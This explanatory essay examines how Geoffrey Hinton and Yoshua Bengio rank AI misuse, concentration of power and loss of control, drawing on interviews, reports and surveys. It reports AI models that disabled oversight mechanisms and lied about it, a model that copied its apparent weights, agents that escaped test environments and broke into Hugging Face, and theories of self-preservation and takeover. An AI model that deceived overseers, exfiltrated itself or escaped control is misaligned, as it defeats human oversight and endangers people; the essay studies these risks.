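# How newly concerned AI scientists weigh misuse and concentrated power against loss of control

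## What misuse, concentration of power and loss of control mean

Since 2023, a number of leading machine learning scientists have warned publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. Other researchers had given similar warnings for many years, and they worried most that AI systems would escape human control. Hinton and Bengio have both put loss of control first at times, but they often also warn about biological weapons, military use, and the power that AI could give a few companies or governments. Whether they fear bad people more than uncontrolled machines therefore needs testing. The answer affects estimates of how hard it will be to avoid catastrophe, because those estimates depend on which dangers are counted.

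The newly concerned scientists are established machine learning researchers, such as Hinton and Bengio, who began to warn publicly of AI catastrophe around 2023 or later. In May 2023 several hundred AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. In *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed "a significant increase in coordinated concern" about extinction.

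The safety community includes the researchers and organisations that worked on catastrophic AI risk before it became a mainstream concern, and those who have joined them since. Its founding texts include Steve Omohundro's 2007 and 2008 papers and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Much of its work is about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so. Critch noted that most research papers on existential risk had until then dealt with the misalignment of a single advanced system.

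The two groups are not sharply separated. Russell was an eminent scientist long before 2023, but he belongs to the older group because his book on controlling AI dates from 2019. He and Hinton both advise the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review, chaired by Bengio, that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A third camp thinks catastrophic loss of control is implausible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in this camp expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

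### Who intends the harm

Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and the system follows their instructions. For example, a person with no training in biology might ask a chatbot for help making a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would give a novice meaningful help of this kind, and they released the models with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can yet say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still holds such a person back.

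Concentration of power means that a person, company or state gains lasting dominance over others by controlling powerful AI. A political leader with sole command of highly capable AI might use it to manipulate a population into accepting permanent rule. Such a leader intends the dominance but perhaps not the harm, since people who seize power commonly believe they will use it well. A market can also concentrate power without anyone planning it. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, the largest firms pull ahead by competing. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) therefore place power concentration among the threats that "no single actor intended".

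Loss of control means that AI systems come to act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little human oversight, might have a goal that differs from what its developers meant. It could copy its weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) to outside servers and keep running after the developers shut down the original, even though no human wanted this. Whether the agent "intended" it depends partly on the definition. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they admit to using a very expansive notion of knowing. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities by a system's observable outputs alone and assume nothing about consciousness.

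Experiments have shown parts of this loss-of-control scenario. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Later publications differ in their assessments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, cites evidence that today's systems do use their limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October,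 rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak but still recommends continued monitoring.

### From accidents and misuse to three categories

Sorting AI risks by intent predates the warnings of 2023. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the website Lawfare, called the division into misuse and accidents "a prevailing approach in the field". Misuse covered cases such as deepfakes made for political disruption. Accidents covered systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. In this scheme, loss of control through misalignment counts as a very large accident.

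Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the labels "misuse" and "accident" both direct attention to the last step before the harm, and they proposed a structural perspective as a complement. Among their examples was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered "misuse" or "accident" apt if a change in one malicious person's motives or one engineer's caution would have greatly reduced the chance of harm. They called the cause structural if the risk would have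 stayed much the same whoever was involved. They suggested that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war structurally, by making states doubt that their missiles would survive a first strike.

Dafoe is also a co-author of the Google DeepMind paper, which keeps this test in its definition of structural risk. The paper divides the old accident category into misalignment and mistakes, in which the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. Shah and colleagues define misuse, misalignment and mistakes by reference to what the developer did not want, so a developer who deliberately uses its own obedient system to seize power fits none of the three. The case is not structural either, because one party is at fault. Shah and colleagues note that their areas are not exhaustive, but this gap concerns concentrated power, the danger that separates many newly concerned scientists from the older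 tradition.

Negligence is also hard to classify. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, participants asked whether calling an unintended catastrophe an "accident" is too lenient on the careless people who caused it. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Critch instead sorted risks by accountability, asking whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately.

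The *International AI Safety Report* uses three categories that correspond roughly to misuse, accident and structure. Both editions have them, but the contents differ.

| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
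| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped topics such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It also dropped the section on market concentration, although in a foreword to the same edition the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the subjects covered. The 2025 section (Bengio, 2025) dealt with the danger that one bug could disable many banks and hospitals at once if they all rely on a few AI systems, rather than with political domination by whoever owns those systems. The omission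 does not show how Bengio himself ranks the risks, since both editions carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent his views as chair, and he has his own three categories of catastrophic risk.

### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control comes in two forms, which Bengio set out most fully in 2025. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop checking because they trust the results. Competition encourages this, since a company or government that insists on human review may fall behind one that does not. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. This is some evidence that effort and trust affect how well people check AI,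 but it comes from an annotation task and is far from showing that a society could lose the ability to reverse its decisions.

In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by concealing what they are doing or resisting shutdown. The loss of control is intentional if somebody designed or instructed the system to behave this way, and unintentional otherwise. Researchers have focused mostly on the active, unintentional kind, which is usually what members of the safety community mean by "loss of control". Its extreme form is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power from humans against their will.

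The 2026 edition covers only active loss of control and leaves the passive form to a footnote, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in its definition. Bengio and colleagues say active loss of control requires systems that have the capabilities to undermine control, have a propensity to use them, and are deployed with enough access to do damage. The 2025 definition spoke of "no clear path to regaining control", but the 2026 edition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery, and adds that even irreversible cases need not end in extinction. Bengio made a similar point in 2025 with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the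 internet.

In the passive form of loss of control, no person or AI acts maliciously. It is closer to the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe than to a machine that resists shutdown. A scientist who ranks "loss of control" first may therefore have either of these quite different futures in mind.

### One capability, several routes to harm

Skill at finding weaknesses in software shows why the categories overlap. In one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. A hacker could misuse this skill to cripple a power grid, and a misaligned system could use it to break into other computers and resist attempts to regain control of it. Bengio accordingly lists cyber offence both under malicious use and among the capabilities that could enable loss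 of control. Persuasion also fits both categories, because a system that can sway voters for a propagandist might also talk its overseers out of switching it off.

Some scenarios combine misuse with loss of control. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. A person might also release an uncontrolled AI on purpose. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit cleanly into a single category.

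The distinction is still useful in practice because the remedies differ. Restricting a model to vetted users hinders hackers but does nothing about a model whose own goals have gone wrong. That problem requires better oversight in training and limits on what the system can access. But the overlap makes it harder to compare the two groups, because a scientist who names cyberattacks as the greatest danger could mean attacks by people or by AI systems.

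### Technical difficulty and overall difficulty

Technical difficulty is easy to confuse with overall difficulty. The first is how hard it is to make a very capable AI system do what its developers intend. The second is how hard it is to avoid catastrophe from any cause, including deliberate human action. The two are nearly the same for someone who worries only about misaligned machines, but they differ once misuse and concentration of power are also considered.

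*Misalignment or misuse* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a case in which technical difficulty is low but overall difficulty is high. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. If alignment turns out to be easy, and a company builds an AGI that reliably does what its operators want, an AI takeover is unlikely. But the few people who command the system would hold more power than any existing technology provides, and they could tell it to take control of a country covertly or to win the population over to their rule. An obedient system would comply, and the result would be a human takeover, in which a small group seizes decisive power with the help of AI that obeys it. The plan depends on alignment succeeding, because operators who cannot steer their system cannot use it to carry out a plan.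 Giving more people access would not reliably prevent a takeover, because any one of them might try the same thing.

The argument assumes that AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity, and someone who doubts that has less reason to fear either kind of takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods could in principle leave the risk of misuse unchanged. But they argue that many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier.

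## How Hinton and Bengio order the dangers, and why

A scientist can put a danger first because it will do harm soonest, because its worst outcome is worse than that of any other danger, or because too few people understand it or work on it. These criteria can produce different rankings. Fraud with cloned voices is urgent but limited in scale, while human extinction may be far off but would be as large a harm as any. Hinton and Bengio have both used all three criteria since 2023, sometimes within one interview, so it matters which one each statement is based on.

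### What Hinton chose to warn about in 2023

Hinton announced at the beginning of May 2023 that he was leaving Google. On PBS NewsHour on 5 May, Geoff Bennett asked him what the risks of AI were (transcript published by Bennett and Cuevas). Hinton listed fake news, online polarisation, unemployment, and the chance that productivity gains would help only the rich. But he said that "many other people talk about those other risks" and that he wanted to talk about superintelligent AI taking control from people.

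Hinton said he emphasized a takeover because it was neglected. He did not claim that it was more likely than mass unemployment or would come sooner. When Bennett objected that talk of a takeover distracts from misinformation, fraud and discrimination, Hinton answered that people should work on those too, and that he only wanted to add another threat. His four examples left out biological weapons and other forms of misuse that are usually compared with loss of control. Only one of them, fake news, clearly involves people using AI to do harm. The interview is therefore weak evidence of how he compared a takeover with terrorism or war.

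Hinton explained the danger in terms of subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal. A traveller who wants to reach the airport, for example, adopts the subgoal of finding a taxi. A capable AI system that can set subgoals would soon notice that more control makes almost every other goal easier to reach. It might then pursue control to carry out a reasonable instruction, without anyone involved being malicious. Hinton expected such a system to get its way by manipulation. He compared people to a two-year-old whose parent asks him to choose between peas and cauliflower, and who does not realise that he could refuse both. A critic could accept most of this argument and still doubt that a system that recognises the value of control will pursue it, since that depends on how developers train the system.

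Hinton brings up malicious people when he discusses solutions. Bennett asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, and Hinton replied, "It's the combination." He said that defence departments develop much of the technology, and that some would like to build in an instruction to "kill people of a particular kind". He had made a similar point two days earlier at EmTech Digital, a technology conference. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him on the difficulty of solving alignment in a world with "bad actors who want to build robot soldiers that kill people". By this reasoning, hostile people also make a takeover more likely, because they have no interest in machines that are kind to everyone.

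Hinton also concentrated on takeover because he thought governments might cooperate to prevent it, which made further effort more likely to do good. A machine takeover would threaten China, America and Europe alike, as a global nuclear war would have done, and governments did cooperate to make nuclear war less likely. Robot soldiers create no such common interest, because a weapon that endangers one country may protect another. But governments will share an interest in preventing takeover only if they think it could really happen and doubt that they could control a powerful AI themselves, since a government that expects its own systems to obey has a reason to build them first.

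Later in 2023, at the Collision conference in Toronto, Hinton spoke more about human wrongdoing. According to Engadget's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced good AI will triumph* (2023), he thought it might be difficult to stop the military-industrial complex from producing battle robots, since companies and armies might "love" wars in which the casualties are replaceable machines. He worried that society would restrain killer robots only after it had seen how awful they were. He also feared that the ruling class would keep the gains from higher productivity and "make the rich richer and the poor poorer". He repeated the subgoal argument in much the same form as in May, but someone who had heard only this talk could have taken him mainly for a critic of armies and employers.

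### Misuse as the more urgent danger

Hinton compared the dangers most directly in an interview with the media executive Hejuan Zhao, who published the transcript on 30 December as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). He told her he would have left Google at 75 anyway, but timed his departure so that he could speak freely to *The New York Times* and warn about superintelligent AI taking control. He said there were "all sorts of risks that are more urgent", which came from bad actors misusing AI. But people did not seem to understand very well that an AI smarter than humans might not need them and "may just take over".

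So Hinton considered misuse the most urgent danger but focused on takeover because people understood it poorly. Misuse requires only systems that people already have, whereas his takeover argument requires systems that are smarter than people. How much more urgent misuse is therefore depends on how soon such systems arrive. In the same interview he said that the flood of money and talented researchers into AI would bring superintelligence even sooner than he had expected, although GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of that year, had disappointed him. If he is right, the gap in urgency is narrowing.

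Hinton's account of the neglect also changed a little. On PBS in 2023 he had said that other people were already talking about the other risks. By the end of 2025 many people were talking about takeover as well, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about extinction. Hinton told Zhao that people had not *understood* the danger. People can discuss a danger without understanding it, but this claim is harder to check, and he offered no evidence beyond his own impression.

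The remedy Hinton proposed to Zhao addresses takeover. He could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, so he suggested that developers build something like maternal instincts into superintelligent systems. He argued that a system that truly cared about people would keep caring even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would not choose to switch off their instincts. The proposal does not by itself stop a person who wants a system without such instincts. Hinton answered that other caring AI systems would have to restrain a rogue one, because human oversight would not be enough. He had earlier doubted this defence, saying at Collision that he was not convinced a good AI could get control of a bad one.

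### Bengio's two problems

Bengio's early writings treat the human danger and the technical danger as parts of one problem. In his May 2023 post *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, he wrote that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent systems, it was not clear how to prevent others from building potentially rogue ones. He defines a rogue AI as a powerful and dangerous system that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended the outcome.

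A month later Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, turned the problem into a questionnaire. He asked experts to give a probability to each of four statements, on the assumption that governments introduce no relevant regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
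- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect humanity.

He then combined the answers into a rough probability of catastrophe:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. B stands for misuse and C for misalignment, and the formula treats them identically, so any ranking comes from the person who fills in the numbers. Suppose that someone gives both B and C a probability of 0.5. The bracket is then 0.75, and ruling out either of them lowers it to 0.5. With 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C, the bracket is 0.95. Ruling out misalignment lowers it only to 0.9, while ruling out misuse lowers it to 0.5. (These numbers are illustrations; Bengio left the values to his respondents.)

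The formula simplifies by treating B and C as independent and by assuming that the same defences work equally well against both, although a government that can stop a terrorist's AI system may be unable to stop one that resists shutdown. Both B and C also begin with a person giving an instruction, out of malice in one case and perhaps out of carelessness in the other. That is why Bengio could add that cutting access to a thousandth would reduce the overall probability by almost the same factor.

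In the FAQ, Bengio also answered the objection that people should ignore extinction because it is so uncertain. He agreed that uncertainty should count, and said this was one reason he cared about AI's current harms. But he thought the size of a harm should count as well, and that extinction would be so great a harm that existing estimates of its probability justified prevention. Taken alone, this reasoning would give priority to whichever danger is most likely to kill everybody. However, Bengio's notion of catastrophe also includes outcomes in which "human rights and democracy are severely hurt", so a lasting dictatorship could qualify even if its rulers never lost control of an AI system.

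In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* that September, Bengio (2023) sorted harms by intention. People may deliberately use AI as a destructive tool. They may cause harm unintentionally, for example with a system that discriminates against women. Or they may lose control of an AI, typically because it has a strong goal of preserving itself. Bengio discussed deliberate destruction and loss of control together, under the heading of rogue AIs, and left unintentional harm aside. He did not say whether misuse or loss of control was worse.

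Bengio also argued in the essay that concentration of power makes the other dangers worse. An authoritarian ruler lacks the checks that would correct a false belief, so he acts on it with too much confidence. Bengio compared such a ruler to a machine learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which commits to the single interpretation that best fits the data, and a democracy to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs every plausible interpretation. An authoritarian regime also cares more about keeping power than about harm to its population. For both reasons, Bengio expected it to make more dangerous decisions about powerful AI. If he is right, protecting democracy would also help prevent loss of control. But the argument does not show that democracies are safe, and Bengio warned that companies and military bodies may neglect safety when they compete.

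Bengio gave his clearest account of the two problems on 6 December 2023, in the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) for a US Senate forum on AI. He named two "core challenges". The first is alignment. Nobody knows how to create advanced AI that reliably follows its developers' intent, so even well-meaning people may create systems with harmful goals. The second is social and political. People who had learned to control AI might still use it to gain economic, political or military dominance. Bengio began with loss of control and said it could jeopardise all of humanity. But solving alignment would leave the political problem in place, and could even enlarge it, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue.

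Bengio's ranking is harder to read because his use of the term concentration of power also covers an AI takeover. In the Senate statement he called concentration of power the common factor behind the risks to democracy, and he said that either a very capable AI or the organisation controlling it could hold such power. In the *Journal of Democracy* he wrote of dangerous power concentration "either at the command of a human or not". His general warnings about concentrated power may therefore be about AI systems as well as human rulers.

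Human malice also plays a part in Bengio's explanation of loss of control. The Senate statement gives three reasons why an AI system might acquire harmful goals. In the "simplest scenario", a person deliberately tells a powerful system to make self-preservation its primary goal, which is both misuse and an intentional loss of control. Bengio wanted the law to treat such an act as a crime, and he pointed out that some AI researchers had publicly said they would like to see AI replace humanity. The second reason is that nobody can reliably give a system desirable goals. The third is that a system trained with rewards may come to treat reward as its goal and take control from its operators to reward itself.

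In mid-2024 Bengio came closer to singling out one point. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that "the most important thing to realize" is that nobody knows how to make an AGI, or anything smarter, behave morally or at least as its developers intend. Human abuse of such systems came after this, as part of what he called the coordination problem, or the politics of AI.

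Bengio added that if humanity coordinated perfectly, it would not, in principle, need to solve alignment, because everyone could agree to avoid experiments that might produce an uncontrolled AGI. Solving alignment would not remove the need for coordination, since a perfectly aligned system could still serve a would-be ruler. This argument gives the political problem more weight than its place in the text suggests. But Bengio did not expect perfect coordination, because countries and companies have competing interests and are racing each other.

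That October, Bengio (2024) put the political questions first in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*. He asked who would control the great power of AGI, to what ends, and whether such concentrated power could threaten democracy. Then, "Beyond the danger of malicious use", he asked whether people know how to control machines smarter than themselves. The essay was about national security, where the question of who holds a weapon naturally comes early, so the order is weak evidence that he had changed his mind since the summer.

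### The joint paper of 2023

Hinton and Bengio also co-wrote, with others, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which appeared in 2023 and later, in revised form, in *Science*. The paper covers misuse before loss of control. AI could enable large-scale crime or terrorism, they write, and in the hands of "a few powerful actors" it could entrench global inequities or make automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance easier. They next warn that autonomous AI agents could amplify many of these risks and create new ones, and only then discuss systems that pursue undesirable goals.

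This sequence seems to follow the order in which the dangers would arrive rather than rank misuse highest. It starts with what people can do with AI as a tool and moves on to what may happen once companies have built systems that act for themselves. Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, a science news portal's summary of the *Science* version, has a similar sequence, from social and economic impacts through malicious uses to possible loss of human control.

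The authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their budgets on assessing and reducing risks of every kind, but did not propose how to divide that money between the dangers. Such a division would show more about their priorities than the order of paragraphs does. On PBS, Hinton had asked for "more or less equal resources" for making AI more powerful and for controlling it and limiting its bad side effects, but he did not say how much should go to control and how much to side effects. A text with many authors is also a compromise, so it shows what they could all accept more reliably than what Hinton or Bengio thinks most dangerous.

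### Bengio's three categories of catastrophe

By the spring of 2025, Bengio's research focused mainly on AI agents. In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he described the dangers of agents that preserve themselves and deceive people. He proposed a safer alternative, "Scientist AI", a system that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it and that could monitor agents. In June he launched LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million in funding, to develop such systems. In an October 2025 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he warned that hyperintelligent machines could develop "preservation goals" of their own (The Next Web, *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*). His choice of research is stronger evidence of his priorities than the order in which he lists the dangers, and he chose loss of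 control more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026.

Bengio's lists of dangers remained broader than his research. In 2025 slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, he placed large-scale malicious use and loss of control together under "Potentially catastrophic events". He placed excessive concentration of economic and military power under "Slower systemic risks". Yet he noted in the same slides that if AI research accelerated, a single company and country could use AGI, and then still more capable systems, "to dominate the world, first economically". The two categories therefore differ partly in speed, and the slower dangers can still be severe.

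In December 2025, Bengio's *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* treated concentration of power as a catastrophe in its own right. It lists three categories: "destructive chaos from weak actors", concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Loss of control comes last, but the list classifies the dangers by who holds the dangerous power, whether people who are otherwise weak, people who are already strong, or the AI systems themselves.

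Separating weak actors from strong ones is useful because the remedies conflict, as Bengio had explained in the Senate statement. If developers publish the most capable models as open weights, terrorists can misuse them and a loss of control becomes more likely. But if a single closed system is far ahead of all the others, its owner may gain excessive power, and a government takeover, a leak or an escape could leave everyone else defenceless. Bengio proposed several publicly funded laboratories in different democracies to try to avoid both outcomes. Someone who worried only about weak actors would have no reason to object to a single, well-guarded laboratory.

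Early in 2026, when the second *International AI Safety Report* came out, Yoshua Bengio told the newsletter *Transformer* that "power issues" deserved more attention from the media and the public. Asked whether researchers could solve alignment before AI transformed society, he said, "I really don't know," and added that he was not confident enough to retire and leave the problem to others. He evidently thought the public underrated concentrated power, but that does not mean he thought it the worse danger.

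### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had also escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into other systems, and Meta reported a similar case in August. No human had told the AI systems to break in, although people usually list cyberattacks under misuse.

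Hinton responded in August at Ai4, an AI conference in Las Vegas. Egan reported for CNN in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton found the incidents "somewhat scary". Hinton said that as the systems got smarter, they would have more complex intentions and "more and more ability to escape control", and people would not keep control simply by outthinking them. He also expected "lots of nasty cyberattacks", because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defender every time. That argument applies equally to human hackers and rogue agents, and he did not separate them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also attended, told CNN that the agents were amoral and were "just trying to complete their goals". This is close to the subgoal argument Hinton made in 2023, when he had no such case to point to.

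Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight in September that AI would be able to design "very nasty viruses", both biological and digital, and carry out devastating cyberattacks, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said there were "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". Viruses and cyberattacks are the standard examples of misuse, but in Hinton's account the AI system itself uses them. In 2023 his examples of weapons had been robot soldiers that people build to kill other people. The breach, in which agents attacked without instructions, may well have encouraged the change. It may also be due to the questions he was asked, which were about whether AI could kill all humans.

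His older worries remained. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* describes an interview with *The Guardian* in which Hinton feared a huge gap between rich and poor, massive unemployment and "society being torn apart". He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks and would rather have the money. He suggested that an AI attack on financial systems or power stations might make people take regulation seriously, as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did in 1979. He also said, "My gut is that we're still in control," so he evidently took the agents' escapes as a warning about future systems.

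Bengio drew a more definite lesson from the incidents. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an opinion piece published in *Time* on 9 September, Bengio (2026) called them a "real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Two days later, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he offered an explanation. Developers first train a model to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals, so the model picks up goal-directed patterns. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The result is a system that searches for actions that will achieve its goals.

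Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so such a system tends to behave as if it wanted them. Agents whose goals overlap also have reason to cooperate. Larger models trained for longer search better, so Bengio expected this misbehaviour to worsen as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train their most advanced models. He presented all this as a set of hypotheses. The incidents fit them, but he had held the central idea about self-preservation since 2023, and it would take controlled experiments to show that these mechanisms caused the breach.

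Bengio's post differs in emphasis from his Senate statement. In 2023 he described a person ordering a machine to preserve itself as the simplest route to loss of control. In 2026 he wrote of the survival goal that "Nobody gives the system that". He had mentioned both routes from the start, but after the breach he focused mostly on the one without a malicious human. He added that his wording should not absolve the developers, because the behaviour follows from the path they chose.

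The breach also gave him stronger evidence. He had conceded to the Senate forum that people could be only so confident about dangers that researchers had not reproduced and studied. In September 2026 he could cite events outside the laboratory, and on the 15th he told the news agency AFP that people like him had been "expecting this for a long time".

The English, Spanish and French versions of that interview differ on how Bengio ranks autonomous action among AI's dangers. In the English version, The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, the sentence "Such autonomous action is the central threat" is the news agency's paraphrase, not a quotation. The Spanish version, Diario Libre's *"Estamos perdiendo el control" de la IA* (2026), describes it as only one of the main threats. Bengio gave the interview in French, and La Gazette France's *"On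 perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* puts autonomous AI at the heart of the "danger", a word the agency quotes from him.

In the French text, but not the English one, Bengio also said that countries might decide to use AI "to dominate other countries", economically, militarily or by influencing public opinion. Someone who read only the English version could wrongly conclude that the breach had made him stop thinking about concentration of power. He also refused to treat extinction as the only outcome that matters. He said that the destruction of humanity was an extreme, and that the collapse of the banking system alone would still be very serious.

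Bengio was still concerned about both dangers in his autumn interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He says he turned his research towards safety because intelligence can serve very bad goals, which may belong to people or to "the AI itself".

For both men, the breach mainly made a danger they had already described more immediate. Hinton's December 2025 comparison relied on misuse being the nearer problem. By August 2026 he was predicting more escapes as systems improved, though he has not publicly withdrawn the comparison. Some of the new emphasis comes from interviewers asking both men about the incidents.

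### Whether either man put misuse first

Hinton explicitly ranked the dangers once, and only by urgency. He did not call misuse the greater harm in any of these interviews, and he described machines taking over as an existential threat. He spoke mostly about takeover because others were already covering the other dangers or understood them better.

Bengio never clearly ranked misuse above loss of control on any criterion. His order of questions in October 2024 and his remark about neglect in 2026 come closest to doing so, but both mainly concern concentrated power, and terrorists and criminals are secondary. More often he declines to choose. International Business Times reports that in March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons it was unacceptable to deploy models "that can be used against us or that could evade human control". The nearest he has come to a ranking is the "most important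 thing" of 2024, which concerns the inability to control advanced AI, and his own research has also moved toward that problem.

Hinton and Bengio each emphasized the danger he thought was neglected, but they chose different dangers. In 2023 Hinton thought too few people were talking about AI takeover, and in 2026 Bengio thought too few were talking about concentrated power. Both may have been right, because three years of publicity about extinction had changed what the public heard. A scientist who chooses the most neglected subject ought to change it as public attention moves, even if his view of the dangers stays the same. So the time Hinton or Bengio gives to a danger in interviews is a poor measure of how bad he thinks it is.

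## What surveys say about the wider field's order of concern

Hinton and Bengio's emphasis in interviews depends partly on who is asking and on recent events. Surveys avoid some of this problem because everyone answers the same questions. Between 2023 and 2025, several teams surveyed AI researchers or panels of AI experts about the dangers of AI. In the three surveys that covered both misuse and loss of control, respondents expressed more concern about misuse, though the gap was wide in one and too small to be sure of in another. No team reported separately on newly concerned scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, so the surveys describe the wider field rather than that group.

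### What most researchers worry about

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers in October 2023. It wrote to people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report 2,778 responses. To keep the survey short, they gave each person only some of the questions, and 1,345 people rated eleven scenarios by how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Five scenarios drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from the largest shares of respondents:

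- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI worsening economic inequality by benefiting some people disproportionately (71%)

Another scenario concerned a powerful AI system whose goals people had set badly, the classic form of misalignment. It fell outside the top five, but each scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of respondents. Its share was therefore between 30% and 71%, lower than the shares for engineered viruses and authoritarian control, but possibly not by much.

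Respondents could give every scenario the highest rating, so these percentages do not show which danger they would have ranked first. Grace and colleagues also point out that a person may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. A researcher who considers deepfakes certain but survivable, and an AI catastrophe unlikely but terrible, could rate the two equally.

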